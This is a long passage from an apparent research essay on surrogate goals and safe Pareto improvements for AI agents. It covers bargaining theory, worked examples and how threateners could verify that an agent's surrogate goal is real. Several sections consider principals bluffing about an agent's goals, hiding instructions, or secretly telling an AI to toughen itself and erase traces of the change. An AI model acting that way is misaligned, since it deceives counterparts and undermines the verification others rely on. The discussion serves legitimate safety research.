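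A follower may even prefer not to see the other side's move. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, gave people in a bargaining experiment the option of committing not to see the other side's demand. Someone who can't see a demand can't give way to it, so the other side has to demand less. The participants learned to use this move, but it took a long time.

A threatener has less reason to avoid learning about a well-designed surrogate goal than the follower in Bagwell's example has to ignore the leader. The follower gets 4 if it ignores the leader and only 2 if it lets the leader commit, but threatener-neutrality means that a threatener loses nothing by learning about the surrogate. If the target also resolves to give in less often to original threats, the threatener might refuse to listen, because learning of that resolve would weaken its position.

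### Delegates with altered incentives

Someone who can't commit to a course of action can appoint a delegate whose goals differ from their own. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applies this to company owners who pay their managers partly on sales. A manager who cares about sales produces more than one who cares only about profit, and a rival who knows this will produce less.

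Suppose two firms make the same product at $40 a unit, and the price in dollars is 130 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 30 units and earns $900. One owner now bases 44% of the manager's incentive on profit and 56% on revenue, so the manager in effect counts only 44% of the costs. If the rival sees this contract, the first firm makes 45 units and the rival cuts its output to 22.5. The first firm's profit rises to $1,012.50, although its manager no longer tries to maximise it. If both owners choose the best contract of this kind and both contracts are visible, each firm makes 36 units and earns $648, which is less than the $900 each earned when both managers maximised profit.

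Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked what happens if the rival can't see the contract. Suppose the rival believes the manager has a sales incentive and makes 22.5 units. The owner could then earn more, about $1,139, by secretly putting the manager back on a pure profit contract and making 33.75 units. The rival can foresee this, so it has no reason to cut its output, and both firms return to 30 units. Announcing one contract and signing another is tempting for the same reason as bluffing about a surrogate goal.

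Katz allowed an exception for cases where no contract can fully align the delegate's incentives with the owner's. For example, a risk-averse manager whose effort the owner can't see will keep some incentives of their own under any contract worth signing. A rival can predict this without reading the contract, so merely hiring such a manager can act as a commitment.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found conditions under which a hidden delegate can still affect the outcome of this game, as Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) explain in *Strategic Delegation*.

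For example, suppose the sum is $10 and the responder binds a delegate in advance to refuse anything below $5. If the proposer expects this instruction, it offers $5, and the instruction never costs the responder anything. The responder therefore has no reason to change it secretly, unlike the owner in Katz's argument. Without a delegate, the responder would be tempted to accept $1 once it was offered, and the proposer would know this.

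But nothing in this example makes the proposer expect the firm instruction. It could equally expect the delegate to accept any offer. If it then offers $1, the delegate refuses and the responder loses that dollar. A secret firm instruction therefore helps the responder only if the proposer already expects it for some other reason.

Fershtman and Gneezy tested delegation in an ultimatum game experiment. When a responder used a delegate whose contract the proposer couldn't see, the responder's share fell because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Proposers gained from using their own delegates, whether delegation was required or optional. Since a proposer's delegate doesn't serve as a commitment, delegation must also affect bargaining in some other way.

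This finding is a problem for anyone who delegates negotiations to an agent and keeps its instructions private. The other side will form its own view of how the agent behaves, and may decide that it gives in easily. A hidden surrogate goal does not by itself affect the target's bargaining position, but using an agent whose instructions are hidden may affect it.

Even when the other party can see a commitment, it helps only if they change their behaviour in response. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners in a laboratory duopoly could choose a sales bonus for their managers, as theory recommends, but rarely did. They were right not to, because when the two firms had different contracts, the managers didn't react as the theory assumes.

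### Preferences that others can partly see

People can show others a contract, but they can't show their preferences as directly. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?*, argued that a conscience can benefit the person who has it if other people can recognise it. An honest person passes up chances to cheat, but gets partners that a known cheat can't get.

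Recognition takes effort, and this limits how common honesty can become. Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each, an honest person with a dishonest partner gets 0, and checking a partner's character reduces the checker's payoff by 1. An honest person who checks can be sure of 3, while one who trusts a random stranger can expect 4 multiplied by the share of honest people. So checking is worthwhile only when fewer than 75% of people are honest. Above that level people stop checking, and cheats prosper until checking is worthwhile again.

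The same could happen with surrogate goals. If nearly every AI agent had a real one, threateners would stop checking, and a principal could then skip the work of making its own agent's surrogate goal real.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, modelled a population where people meet at random to play a game and act on their preferences, and where preferences that earn higher material payoffs become more common. Each person sees the other's preferences with some fixed probability. A stable outcome has to be efficient if everybody can see preferences, while if nobody can, it has to be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying material game, as if preferences had no strategic effect. For outcomes without randomising, both conclusions mostly hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent, but an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when nobody can see preferences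 may become unstable with even the slightest chance of seeing them.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed more generally, in *What to Maximize If You Must*, that in almost every game a player gains materially from some distortion of its preferences because of how opponents respond. They also showed that this can remain true when opponents see those preferences imperfectly.

The two firms show why a commitment can work even if the other party has only a small chance of seeing it. If one firm makes 31 units instead of 30 and the rival doesn't notice, its profit falls by only $1. If the rival notices and cuts back to 29.5, its profit rises by $14.50. So a 10% chance that the rival notices is enough to make the extra unit worthwhile.

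In the next table, the firm fixes its output in advance. The rival either sees that output exactly or knows that it has seen nothing. If it has seen nothing, it correctly guesses what the firm has an incentive to do.

| Chance that the rival sees the output | Output the firm chooses | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | $900 |
| 10% | 31.0 | $915 |
| 50% | 36 | $972 |
| 90% | 42.9 | $1,010 |
| 100% | 45 | $1,012.50 |

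The advantage grows steadily here, without the sudden collapse in Bagwell's example. Bagwell's follower always gets a signal but can't tell a false one from a true one, so it can dismiss any signal it doesn't expect as an error. The rival here sometimes sees nothing, but it can trust whatever it does see. A check that is sometimes unavailable is therefore better for making a commitment credible than one that is always available but sometimes wrong.

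### What carries over to surrogate goals

Most of these results concern a party that wants to improve its bargaining position. The first mover, the owner with the aggressive manager and the responder with the stubborn delegate all gain at the other side's expense. A surrogate goal should leave the target's bargaining position unchanged, so the advantages that Fershtman and Judd or Heifetz and colleagues describe don't justify adopting one. But they do give the threatener a reason to be suspicious, because a principal that can visibly change its agent's preferences would often gain by also making the agent a little tougher.

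An unseen surrogate goal is merely useless, but some safe Pareto improvements backfire if the other side doesn't notice them. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so Robot 2 controls access tightly, which slows both down. If Robot 1's owner commits it not to steal, and Robot 2 can see this, Robot 2 can relax its controls and both owners gain. But if Robot 2 doesn't know about the commitment and keeps its controls, the robots never get anything done, and Robot 1's owner would have been better off letting it steal.

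The principal is still tempted to cheat. In the earlier example, it loses 180 on average to an original threat, 60 with a real surrogate goal that the threatener trusts, and nothing with a successful bluff. If the threatener is certain that the surrogate goal is real, it will dismiss any contrary evidence as an error, so the principal will prefer to bluff. So when the check can err, there is no equilibrium in which every target adopts a real surrogate goal and every threatener believes it is real.

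As in Bagwell's game, a mixed equilibrium preserves most of the benefit. Suppose the check is right 90% of the time and the threatener loses half as much from the surrogate threat as from the original, so that it must be about 94% sure the surrogate goal is real before it will switch. In the mixed equilibrium, 99.3% of targets have real surrogate goals. A threatener whose check suggests a fake still makes the surrogate threat 60% of the time, because the check is much more likely to have misjudged a real goal than to have caught a fake one. The principal's average loss is about 65, only slightly more than the 60 with a perfect check.

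This equilibrium requires the threatener to start with a lot of trust. If threateners expect most targets to bluff, a favourable result from the same check won't persuade them. Someone who starts at even odds would be only 90% sure afterwards, which isn't sure enough to switch. Surrogate goals would then fail to deflect threats even though the check was fairly accurate, and principals would have no reason to adopt them.

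Checks that never err work better, even if they are often unavailable. Suppose the threatener has some chance of learning for certain whether the surrogate goal is real, and otherwise learns nothing. The target must choose between a real goal and a bluff without knowing whether the threatener will find out. If a bluff is exposed, the threatener targets the original goal and the principal loses 180 on average. With a real goal, the principal always loses 60 if the threatener trusts it. So once the chance of exposure reaches one third, every target does best to adopt a real surrogate goal, and threateners can safely believe in it even when they haven't checked.

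The critical chance is the share of the principal's original expected loss that comes from giving in, here 60 out of 180. For the business owner threatened with hostile advertisements, it would be 105 out of 225, or 47%. Spot checks therefore work best when the target rarely gives in and the threatened harm is large, which is also when a surrogate goal saves the most.

These figures assume that the target can't interfere with the check. A bluffer who can block it, and make this look like bad luck, runs no risk of exposure. The next table compares the principal's average loss in the two cases:

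| Chance that an honest check succeeds | Loss if the target can't block the check | Loss if a bluffer can block it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 180 |
| 10% | 144 | 150 |
| 25% | 90 | 120 |
| 33% | 60 | 108 |
| 50% | 60 | 90 |

Bluffers' ability to hide harms honest targets, because it gives a threatener that sees nothing reason to suspect a bluff. A principal with a real surrogate goal therefore gains by giving up control over when the goal is checked and by whom.

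## What exactly has to be shown to the threatener

A threatener with an honest way to check the target still has to know what to check. Suppose the rival in the advertising example confirms that the owner's AI agent really hates to see money burned. The rival still doesn't know whether the agent would leave the market to prevent it, whether the owner can step in and refuse, or whether the owner has used the surrogate goal as an excuse to make the agent more stubborn. A careful threatener would want evidence for four claims:

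- The agent disvalues the surrogate outcome.
- It gives in to surrogate threats as often as it would have given in to original ones.
- No hidden instruction, and nobody behind the agent, overrides this.
- The principal hasn't made the agent tougher because threats against it are now harmless.

Toughness is the hardest of these to check, because the threatener has to compare the agent with a version of it that nobody built.

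### Disliking the surrogate outcome

Oesterheld and colleagues write that a surrogate goal is credible only if the threatener trusts that the agent cares about the surrogate outcome as much as about the original harm. If the agent only mildly dislikes money being burned, a threat to burn money won't make it leave a market.

The threatener cares about the agent's dislike of the surrogate outcome only because it makes the agent give in. A concession-equivalent target, which responds to the surrogate threat as it would to the original one, may have no new goal. Baumann makes a similar point about updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the best overall policy in advance instead of the best action at each moment. Such an agent could take surrogate threats seriously only because that is a good policy. The claim that it has a surrogate goal would then be false, but the threatener would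 lose nothing.

A real dislike is still useful evidence, because it predicts what the agent will do in situations that nobody has tested. An agent that has only learned to respond to threats to burn $100 in cash might ignore a threat to shred a cheque, while an agent that dislikes money being destroyed would respond to both.

If the surrogate goal switches on only in response to a threat, an outsider can't detect it from ordinary behavior and has to inspect the trigger or stage a threat. A staged threat must be convincing, because the trigger should respond only to serious threats. Baumann expects that even building an agent that can tell threats from mutually beneficial trade will be quite difficult.

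### Giving in as often

Small differences in the concession rate matter. In the earlier example with a prize of 100 and a concession rate of 60%, an original threat was worth 52 to the threatener. If a surrogate threat costs 10 to carry out, it is worth 52 only if the target gives in about 56.4% of the time. An agent who has a real surrogate goal but gives in to 56% of surrogate threats and 60% of original ones therefore deflects no threats, because original threats are still worth slightly more to the threatener.

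A gap like this could easily arise by accident. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a language model may be less inclined to give in if it knows that a threat is a surrogate threat and that no real harm will come to the user. One of their designs therefore keeps the model from knowing which kind of threat it faces when it decides how to respond.

Equal average concession rates aren't enough either. Suppose an agent gives in to 90% of small demands and 30% of large ones when its original goal is threatened, and to 60% of all demands when its surrogate goal is threatened. If small and large demands are equally common, both averages are 60%. But a threatener with a small demand will keep threatening the original goal, and one with a large demand will succeed twice as often by threatening the surrogate. This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk defines concession equivalence separately for every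 demand.

The target's allies can also affect how often the target gives in. Alice's relatives don't want her to die, so if Bob threatens her life, they may press her to pay or help her pay. If only Alice fears platinum spheres, Bob loses that help when he threatens to make spheres instead. Baumann points out that if each member of a family adopts a different surrogate goal, a threatener may go back to the original goal because it lets him threaten all of them at once. Bob would therefore also want to know what Alice's relatives care about.

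### Nothing that overrides the agent

According to the researcher Vojtěch Kovařík, a representative in a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) would have to show the other side its instructions for handling the arrangement, prove that it plays in the way the arrangement assumes, and prove that it has no further instructions of this kind.

The last proof is much harder than the rest. The business owner can easily show the rival a clause telling the agent to care about burned money. But to rule out another clause, such as "refer any demand to leave the market to me", the rival has to see the complete instructions and confirm that the agent runs on them.

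Even after seeing the agent's complete instructions, the rival also needs to know who could stop or replace the agent before it carries out a concession. Kovařík gives the example of a head of state who threatens a suicidal war unless some demand is met, and who is stubborn enough to go through with it. A coup could remove the leader first, so the leader's personal commitment doesn't commit the state. The same problem applies to a target's commitment to concede. The target's agent may sincerely want to leave the market to keep the rival's $100 from being burned, but the owner sees only that someone else's money is about to burn, and can dismiss the agent before it signs anything.

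### The caravan and the bandits

A principal can make an agent tougher without hiding an instruction or breaking a promise. Insured people sometimes take more risks because a loss costs them less, which economists call moral hazard. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects a similar effect with SPIs. Even if an SPI itself leaves everyone's demands unchanged, agents might start with higher demands because they expect it to make conflict less harmful.

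This is Kovařík's main objection to surrogate goals and SPIs. In his example, a merchant sends a caravan through a forest where there are bandits. The goods are worth $10, and each side spends $1 on food. If armed bandits stop the caravan and it gives in, $2 of goods get trampled and the two sides split the rest, leaving each with a payoff of 3. If it resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides, and each gets −2. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they can forage for food and get 0, while the caravan gets 9.

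Bandits could also come unarmed, but normally they'd get nowhere, because the caravan gives in only to weapons. Now the merchant promises to treat unarmed bandits as if they had weapons. The payoffs, with the caravan's first, are:

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan's behaviour stays the same, both sides gain, whether it gives in or resists. A caravan that gives in no longer loses goods to trampling, so each side gets 4 instead of 3. A caravan that resists drives the bandits off, so the merchant gets 9 instead of −2 and the bandits lose 1 instead of 2.

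But the merchant now has a reason to change the caravan's orders. Suppose a share 1 − ε of bandits come unarmed and the remaining ε still bring weapons. On average, a caravan that always resists earns 9(1 − ε) − 2ε, and one that always gives in earns 4(1 − ε) + 3ε. Resisting gains 5 against unarmed bandits and loses 5 against armed ones, so it pays whenever ε is below one half:

| Share of bandits who come armed | Always resist | Always give in |
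|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 3.3 |

A merchant who promised to treat unarmed bandits exactly like armed ones can keep that promise while ordering the guards to resist everyone. The bandits who relied on the promise then lose 1 per robbery, when they used to make 3.

Bandits who foresee this, and who can let the merchant know in advance whether they will be armed, do better to keep their weapons. The merchant then tells the guards to give in, and the bandits still make 3. Suppose they assign probability *t* to the merchant switching to resistance if they give up their weapons. Coming unarmed is then worth 4 − 5*t*, which is more than 3 only if *t* is below 20%. Compared with coming armed, they gain 1 if the merchant gives in and lose 4 if the merchant resists, so a little suspicion is enough to deter them.

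If the bandits had no influence on the merchant's orders, they would come unarmed whatever orders they expected, since 4 is better than 3 and −1 is better than −2. The threatener in the example with a prize of 100 is in the same position if the principal has already cut the agent's concession rate from 60% to 30% for both kinds of threat. An original threat is then worth 16 and a surrogate threat at half the cost is worth 23, so the threatener should still make the surrogate threat, although it used to expect 52. Being tougher about everything therefore deflects threats at the threatener's expense, whereas being tougher only about the surrogate fails to deflect them. The threatener's defence against general toughness is to refuse, visibly and early, to have anything to do with surrogate goals.

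Repeated dealings can deter the merchant from cheating. Kovařík notes that if the game goes on indefinitely, there is an equilibrium where caravans give in and bandits come unarmed, because the bandits would go back to their weapons if the merchants started to resist. With these payoffs, a merchant who cheats gains 5 once and then loses 1 on every later trip, so a merchant who expects more than five further trips does better by not cheating. The bandits can easily enforce this arrangement when any resistance is a breach. But if the caravan used to resist 40% of the time, they would need many robberies to notice that it now resists more often.

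In the original story, driving the bandits out is good for the merchant. If they can earn 1 by farming, they give up robbery and the merchant keeps 9. But Kovařík also considers rangers who take a share of the goods in return for keeping the forest clear of monsters. If the merchant's toughness drives the rangers away, the road becomes too dangerous to use, so the merchant stays at home and earns 0, compared with 3 under the old arrangement.

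### Toughening that leaves no trace

Kovařík argues that for an SPI to work fully as intended, everyone has to act as if it didn't exist, except in the situation where it applies. He imagines a "Surrogate Fairy" who appears after the caravan has left and nobody can change its orders. Before then, no one has suspected that she exists. She offers both sides a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with milder ones. They can safely sign because neither side can have prepared for her visit.

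Real principals know about the surrogate goal in advance, and Kovařík lists several ways this knowledge could affect their agents. A principal might tell an AI system to make itself more aggressive and erase any sign of the change. Or the principal might adopt surrogate goals honestly but years later start to favour aggressive negotiators, perhaps without noticing, because conflicts now do less harm.

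Stubborn caravans will spread even if nobody plans it, as long as caravans differ at random and merchants copy whatever earns more. In Kovařík's process, each strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to *e* raised to the power of its payoff. Suppose all bandits come unarmed and 1% of caravans resist. Resisters earn 9 and the rest earn 4, so the ratio of resisters to others is multiplied by *e*⁵, or about 148, each round. Resisters make up 60% of caravans after one round and over 99% after two. A formula less sensitive to payoffs would slow this growth but wouldn't reverse it.

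In that population, an inspector could read every caravan's orders and interview every merchant without finding a dishonest one. A caravan that resists because its merchant exploited the device has the same orders as one that would have resisted anyway.

Kovařík expects surrogate goals to work in some settings and fail in others, and he guesses that SPIs will achieve roughly what people already achieve through contracts and partial transparency. He also suggests remedies, such as agents that commit not to change their policy for a set period, and side payments to whichever party would otherwise lose. A side payment would work in the caravan story, where both sides end up with 4 if the caravan resists and the merchant then pays the bandits 5. But to set the payment, the merchant has to know that the bandits would otherwise have made 3, and one attraction of surrogate goals was that nobody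 had to estimate this.

### Two promises that sound alike

The AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that a caravan can adopt the device without the bandits' agreement. In his version, the bandits carry toy guns that fire foam darts, and the caravan commits to resisting toy guns as often as it would resist real ones. Any guard hit by a dart has to lie down and play dead until the robbery is over, since otherwise the bandits could make the threat but never win the fight.

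Kovařík objected that the merchant would then want to resist more. Shah answered that the commitment was supposed to rule this out. As they went on, it turned out that they had two different promises in mind:

- The caravan will respond to toy guns in the same way as it responds to real guns.
- The caravan will work out the right response for a world where bandits have only real guns, and then use that response against toy guns too.

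A merchant who orders the guards to resist everyone keeps the weaker promise, to respond alike, but breaks the stronger one, about the world with only real guns. Shah thinks bandits should switch to toy guns only in return for the stronger promise, since the weaker one can leave them worse off than before. He thinks a caravan company known for keeping the stronger promise would do well, because bandits would bring toy guns to its caravans and real guns to everyone else's.

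Kovařík accepted the distinction but said he had no idea how anyone could make the stronger promise. A world where nobody had thought of the device might have had a very different history, and it might be unclear who would count as "you" in it. He found the promise more realistic for a very powerful AI system than for a human institution.

This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Shah describes a commitment that would work if bandits could verify it, and Kovařík doubts that they would have any definite fact to verify. The caravan game clearly has one, because the right response to armed bandits follows from a table of four outcomes. A real company's firmness depends on whom it hired, what it learned and how its competitors behaved, all of which could have been different.

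### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda proposes two ways to make the requirement precise, and links the more demanding one to Kovařík's objection. It states both in terms of what an agent demands in bargaining:

- **Participation independence:** the agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

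The agenda gives the example of an agent that demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

For a target, the equivalent question is how often it gives in. The merchant whose guards resist everyone satisfies participation independence, because armed and unarmed bandits meet the same resistance. But he violates foreknowledge independence, because he would have told the guards to give in if he had known these bandits would bring weapons.

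The argument for participation independence is simple. If the condition holds, joining the SPI leaves a counterpart in no worse a bargaining position than refusing would. According to the agenda, the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider that condition important.

The caravan example suggests one reason they might. Once the guards have orders to resist everyone, bandits lose 2 if they come armed and only 1 if they don't, so they do better to leave their weapons behind. But bandits with a firm reputation for always carrying weapons would have met a caravan with orders to give in, and gained 3. Participation independence removes the reason to refuse a surrogate in a given encounter, but bandits still have a reason to become known for always refusing. Under foreknowledge independence, that reputation gains them nothing, because the caravan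 gives in to unarmed bandits whenever it would have given in to bandits who were sure to be armed.

The agenda mentions another advantage, which is that adopting an SPI won't make conflict more likely with counterparts who never use SPIs, if the principal sets its demands as though it couldn't rely on the SPI. A merchant who has toughened his orders and then meets armed bandits gets −2 instead of 3.

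Foreknowledge independence is much harder to show than participation independence. To test participation independence, an outsider can run the agent's finished policy against a counterpart that takes part and one that doesn't. If the agent demands 60% both times, it passes. But the finished policy doesn't show whether the agent would once have settled for 50%. To find that out, the outsider has to learn what the principal expected when it chose the policy, and work out what it would have chosen if it had expected something else. The principal is often a person or a company, and nobody can rerun its past with different beliefs. Asking the principal won't help much, since one that wants 60% will say it always did.

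Participation independence can be hard to show too. The agenda's formal definition also covers how the principal chose the policy, because a principal that sees its counterpart decide first could choose a tougher policy in response. This can't happen if both sides commit at the same time without seeing each other's choice, so the outsider then only has to test the policy. DiGiovanni and colleagues' 2024 paper assumes such a setting, and also assumes that each party can verify exactly how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments.

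Foreknowledge independence is at least easier to define than Shah's stronger promise, even if it is no easier to observe. The principal has to consider one counterpart that is sure to refuse, rather than imagine a world where nobody ever thought of surrogate goals. The agenda treats both definitions as provisional.

### Lawyers paid by the modified payoffs

Oesterheld replied to Kovařík that the assumption was not so unrealistic. He imagined two parties who each send a lawyer to play the game for them. Both parties sign contracts that pay the lawyers according to the modified payoffs and rule out any other payment. The lawyers may know that their clients don't care about water guns, but they still earn the most by acting as if the clients did.

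Suppose the merchant hires a lawyer on these terms to travel with the caravan, and pays her 10% of the payoff as defined in the contract. If she gives in to unarmed bandits, that payoff is 3, as it would be for an armed robbery. If she resists, it is −2, although the merchant really gets 9. She therefore earns 0.5 more by giving in, so she has no reason to resist even if the merchant begs her to.

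The ban on other payments is essential because a secret bonus of 0.6 would change the lawyer's mind, and her resistance would be worth 5 to the merchant. So the bandits need to see the contract and rule out any secret bonus.

This arrangement replaces a question about someone's mind with one about money, which outsiders can usually investigate more easily. The weak point is the choice of lawyer. A merchant who knows that the bandits will come unarmed might hire someone famous for never backing down, and her contract would look like anyone else's. Oesterheld acknowledges this, but thinks that a client would often use their regular lawyer, and doubts that people can easily tell how aggressive different lawyers are. Kovařík suspects that people are better at this than they realise, and suggests that clients may already choose lawyers for their aggressiveness.

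The bandits can partly check for themselves whether the merchant picked his lawyer to exploit the device. If she already worked for him when he first heard of it, he can't have picked her for that reason. If he hired her last week, they should look at her record.

### Letting the changed agent decide

Oesterheld's other reply concerns agents that change their own goals immediately. Once such an agent has the surrogate goal, its changed goals guide everything it does. A merchant who has really come to dread a clash with unarmed bandits as much as a bloody fight does not want to order the guards to resist. He also does not want to hire tougher guards, because he now expects to suffer when they refuse.

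This can fail if people know about the surrogate goal long before it is adopted. In Oesterheld's example, someone will hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years and already knows that it will have a surrogate goal. Until then, they care only about the original goal as they make many decisions, including how to train their AI systems. If knowing about the surrogate goal influences those decisions, the agent may already be tougher by the time it acquires that goal.

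The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda raises the possibility that verification would be simpler if a principal gave its AI a surrogate goal and delegated to it fully. Counterparts would then only have to verify the change of goals, without needing to know how the AI would have bargained otherwise. The agenda leaves the question open but explains why the approach might work. Whoever sets the AI's demands after it adopts the surrogate goal has a stake in the threats that follow and doesn't want to provoke them, whereas someone who sets the demands earlier has no such stake.

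Full delegation is a strong condition. The merchant might let a changed caravan leader make every decision at the roadside but choose the leader, the route and the number of guards himself. He could make any of these choices with the surrogate goal in mind. The agenda lists as an open problem which bargaining decisions a principal has to leave to a successor with a surrogate goal.

The changed agent's new goal may also lead it to make itself a harder target. Kovařík notes that someone who fears water guns as much as real ones might campaign to ban water guns. The campaign would be sincere, but it would make surrogate threats harder to carry out, and a threatener could hardly tell it from a deliberate defence. He suggests making the agent fear a water gun only when the person holding it has agreed to the SPI.

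Baumann gives another reason for a target to adopt the surrogate goal before doing anything else. The target may also want to take measures that threateners dislike, such as a firm commitment never to give in, and threateners may punish it for doing so. He suggests that if the target already has a surrogate goal, this punishment will also be directed at that goal. This order makes sense for the target, but a threatener who has read Baumann will see that a surrogate goal may be the first step towards a tougher policy. The threatener therefore has a reason to ask what the target has committed itself not to do later.

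### A checklist for the threatener

Statistical tests can settle some of these questions, but they need a lot of data. If an agent gives in to 60% of original threats and 56% of surrogate ones, a tester needs about 2,400 threats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A tester with access to a copy of an AI agent could test that many in an afternoon. Nobody could do this with a government commission, so a threatener facing people has to rely more on contracts and incentives.

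| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Evidence that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent disvalues the surrogate outcome. | It makes real sacrifices to prevent that outcome under many unfamiliar threats, or someone with full access confirms the goal. | The agent or its principal describes the goal. It behaves normally when nobody is threatening it. |
| It gives in as often as to an original threat. | In matched tests with the same demand and equally credible threats, the rates agree for every size of demand, and the agent can't tell a test from the real thing. | The averages agree, or the agent gives in a few times. |
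| Nothing overrides it. | The threatener sees the complete instructions, confirms that the agent runs on them, and knows who could stop, replace or bribe the agent before it has conceded. | The principal shows only the clause that creates the surrogate goal. |
| The principal hasn't made it tougher. | The concession policy dates from before the principal knew about surrogate goals, or an agent that already had the goal made all the relevant choices. | The agent treats threateners who accept the surrogate in the same way as those who don't. |

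When the principal can offer neither kind of proof about toughness, a threatener could compare agents that have surrogate goals with similar agents that don't. If those without give in to 60% of threats and those with give in to 45%, the agents with surrogate goals have probably become tougher, even if no principal intended it. The comparison can also detect the slow drift towards stubbornness that Kovařík describes, which inspections of individual agents would miss. But it can't show that a particular agent would have given in more often without its surrogate goal, and principals with stubborn agents may be more likely to adopt surrogate goals.

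The question of general toughness matters only to a threatener that deals with the same principals repeatedly, or whose known attitude to surrogate goals affects how principals design their agents. A threatener that meets a finished agent once, and can't influence how anyone builds the next one, only has to choose between the original threat and the surrogate threat. Past toughening doesn't change which of them is better.

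## Announcing the change and backing it by conduct

Most surrogate goals have to be announced, because nobody would think of threatening Alice with a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across unless she told them about it. The announcement also has to be specific. Baumann considers an indirect surrogate goal, where Alice cares about whatever surrogate she would choose if she could work out all the details. He notes that nobody can threaten an indeterminate goal, so threateners might go back to her original one. He also thinks threateners might raise the subject themselves, explaining the idea to future targets in exchange for a goal that is slightly easier to threaten.

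### Why announcements are cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and doesn't bind the speaker. People still learn from cheap talk when nobody gains by lying. Drivers believe each other's turn signals, for example, because hardly anyone benefits from signalling left and turning right. But with surrogate goals, a bluffer gains even more from being believed than a sincere target does.

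Suppose a threatener demands $100, the target gives in 60% of the time, and carrying out a threat against the original goal would do $1,000 of damage. If the threatener doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, it threatens the original goal and the principal loses $460 on average. If it does believe, a principal with a sincere target loses an average of $60 from giving in, while a principal with a bluffing target refuses every surrogate threat and loses nothing. Being believed therefore saves the first principal $400 and the second $460. Since both benefit, both will make the same announcement, and the threatener can't use it to tell them apart.

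The announcement also has to overcome what the threatener already believes. Baumann points out that people often infer someone's goals from what most people want. In a fist fight, your opponent assumes that a punch in the face will hurt you because it hurts everyone. If you say that you would hate a light tap on the chest even more, he has no reason to believe you. Suppose a threatener initially believes that one in a hundred people who make such claims are sincere. In the earlier example, where the surrogate threat cost half as much as the original, the threatener had to be 94% sure that the target was sincere. To become that sure, it would need evidence about 1,500 times more likely to come from a sincere target than from a bluffer.

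Baumann concludes that one person can't really introduce a surrogate goal alone in these circumstances. A large part of the population would have to endorse it and react accordingly, which may help explain why surrogate goals are so rare in practice. Another weakness of the tap is that, unlike a punch, it can't knock you out and stop you fighting back. You would have to act out that effect too, which Baumann thinks is hard to do credibly.

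### What a reputation adds

An announcement puts the target on record, so if the same threatener comes back, or if threateners share information, they can compare what the target said with what it did. Shah's caravan company, which bandits know for honouring its promise about toy guns, depends on a record like this.

Repeated dealings give a bluffer a reason to act as if its surrogate goal were real. Suppose threateners believe in the goal but would stop believing after one more refusal. Giving in now costs the bluffer $100. If it refuses, later threats will target its original goal and cost it $460 each, instead of the $60 each it would lose by continuing to behave like a sincere target. If it expects even one more threat, it does better to give in.

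A threatener that has never met the target can sometimes rely on a third party's experience. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives an example with three agents. A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their shared history, so A and C can verify their agreements through B.

But a record built on small demands may not carry over to large ones. If the bluffer expects five more threats like the first, it values its credibility at $2,000. It will give in to a demand for $100 and refuse one for $5,000, however many times it has paid the smaller sum. The same essay states more generally that where stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. Higher stakes can also leave fewer future dealings to protect, since one side may wipe out the other.

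Commenting on that essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this problem partly corrects itself. If honesty at low stakes is weak evidence, dishonest agents have less reason to bother with it, which makes it stronger evidence, until the two effects balance. Suppose half of all targets are sincere, and every sincere target keeps its word in small matters. If every insincere target does the same, a threatener who sees a clean record can be only 50% confident that the target is sincere. If only one in five insincere targets does so, that confidence rises to 83%. It reaches 94% only if no more than about 6% of them do, and more would be tempted to build a clean record if it were that convincing. A record therefore keeps some value as evidence, though probably not enough to persuade a threatener who needs to be nearly certain.

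He also suggested that parties who meet early and often can steer towards a future where many small dealings, rather than a few large ones, settle the important questions. A threatener might trust a target to pay $5,000 in fifty instalments, at least until the last few. His other worry was that very different minds may read a record differently. He imagined a world where everyone takes constant lying about small matters as a sign of honesty about large ones.

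Reputation can also hurt the target, because a target that earns trust by giving in to surrogate threats becomes known for giving in. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), an essay about agents that rush to bind themselves before others do, gives the example of a pupil who refuses to hand over lunch money because paying would invite more bullying. Shah assumed that bandits would threaten everyone at about the same rate, and he warned against making a caravan too easy to threaten. In the example above, the principal loses $60 per threat instead of $460, so threats would have to become nearly eight times as common before the reputation left it worse off.

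### Acting on the goal in ordinary life

People's everyday behaviour usually shows what they care about. Someone who looks both ways before crossing the road and sees a doctor about chest pains probably wants to stay alive. Alice can't easily give this kind of evidence that she cares about platinum spheres, because a good surrogate goal shouldn't take time or money away from her other goals. Baumann thinks a surrogate goal can't be credible without interfering with an agent's other goals if behaviour is the main evidence of the agent's values.

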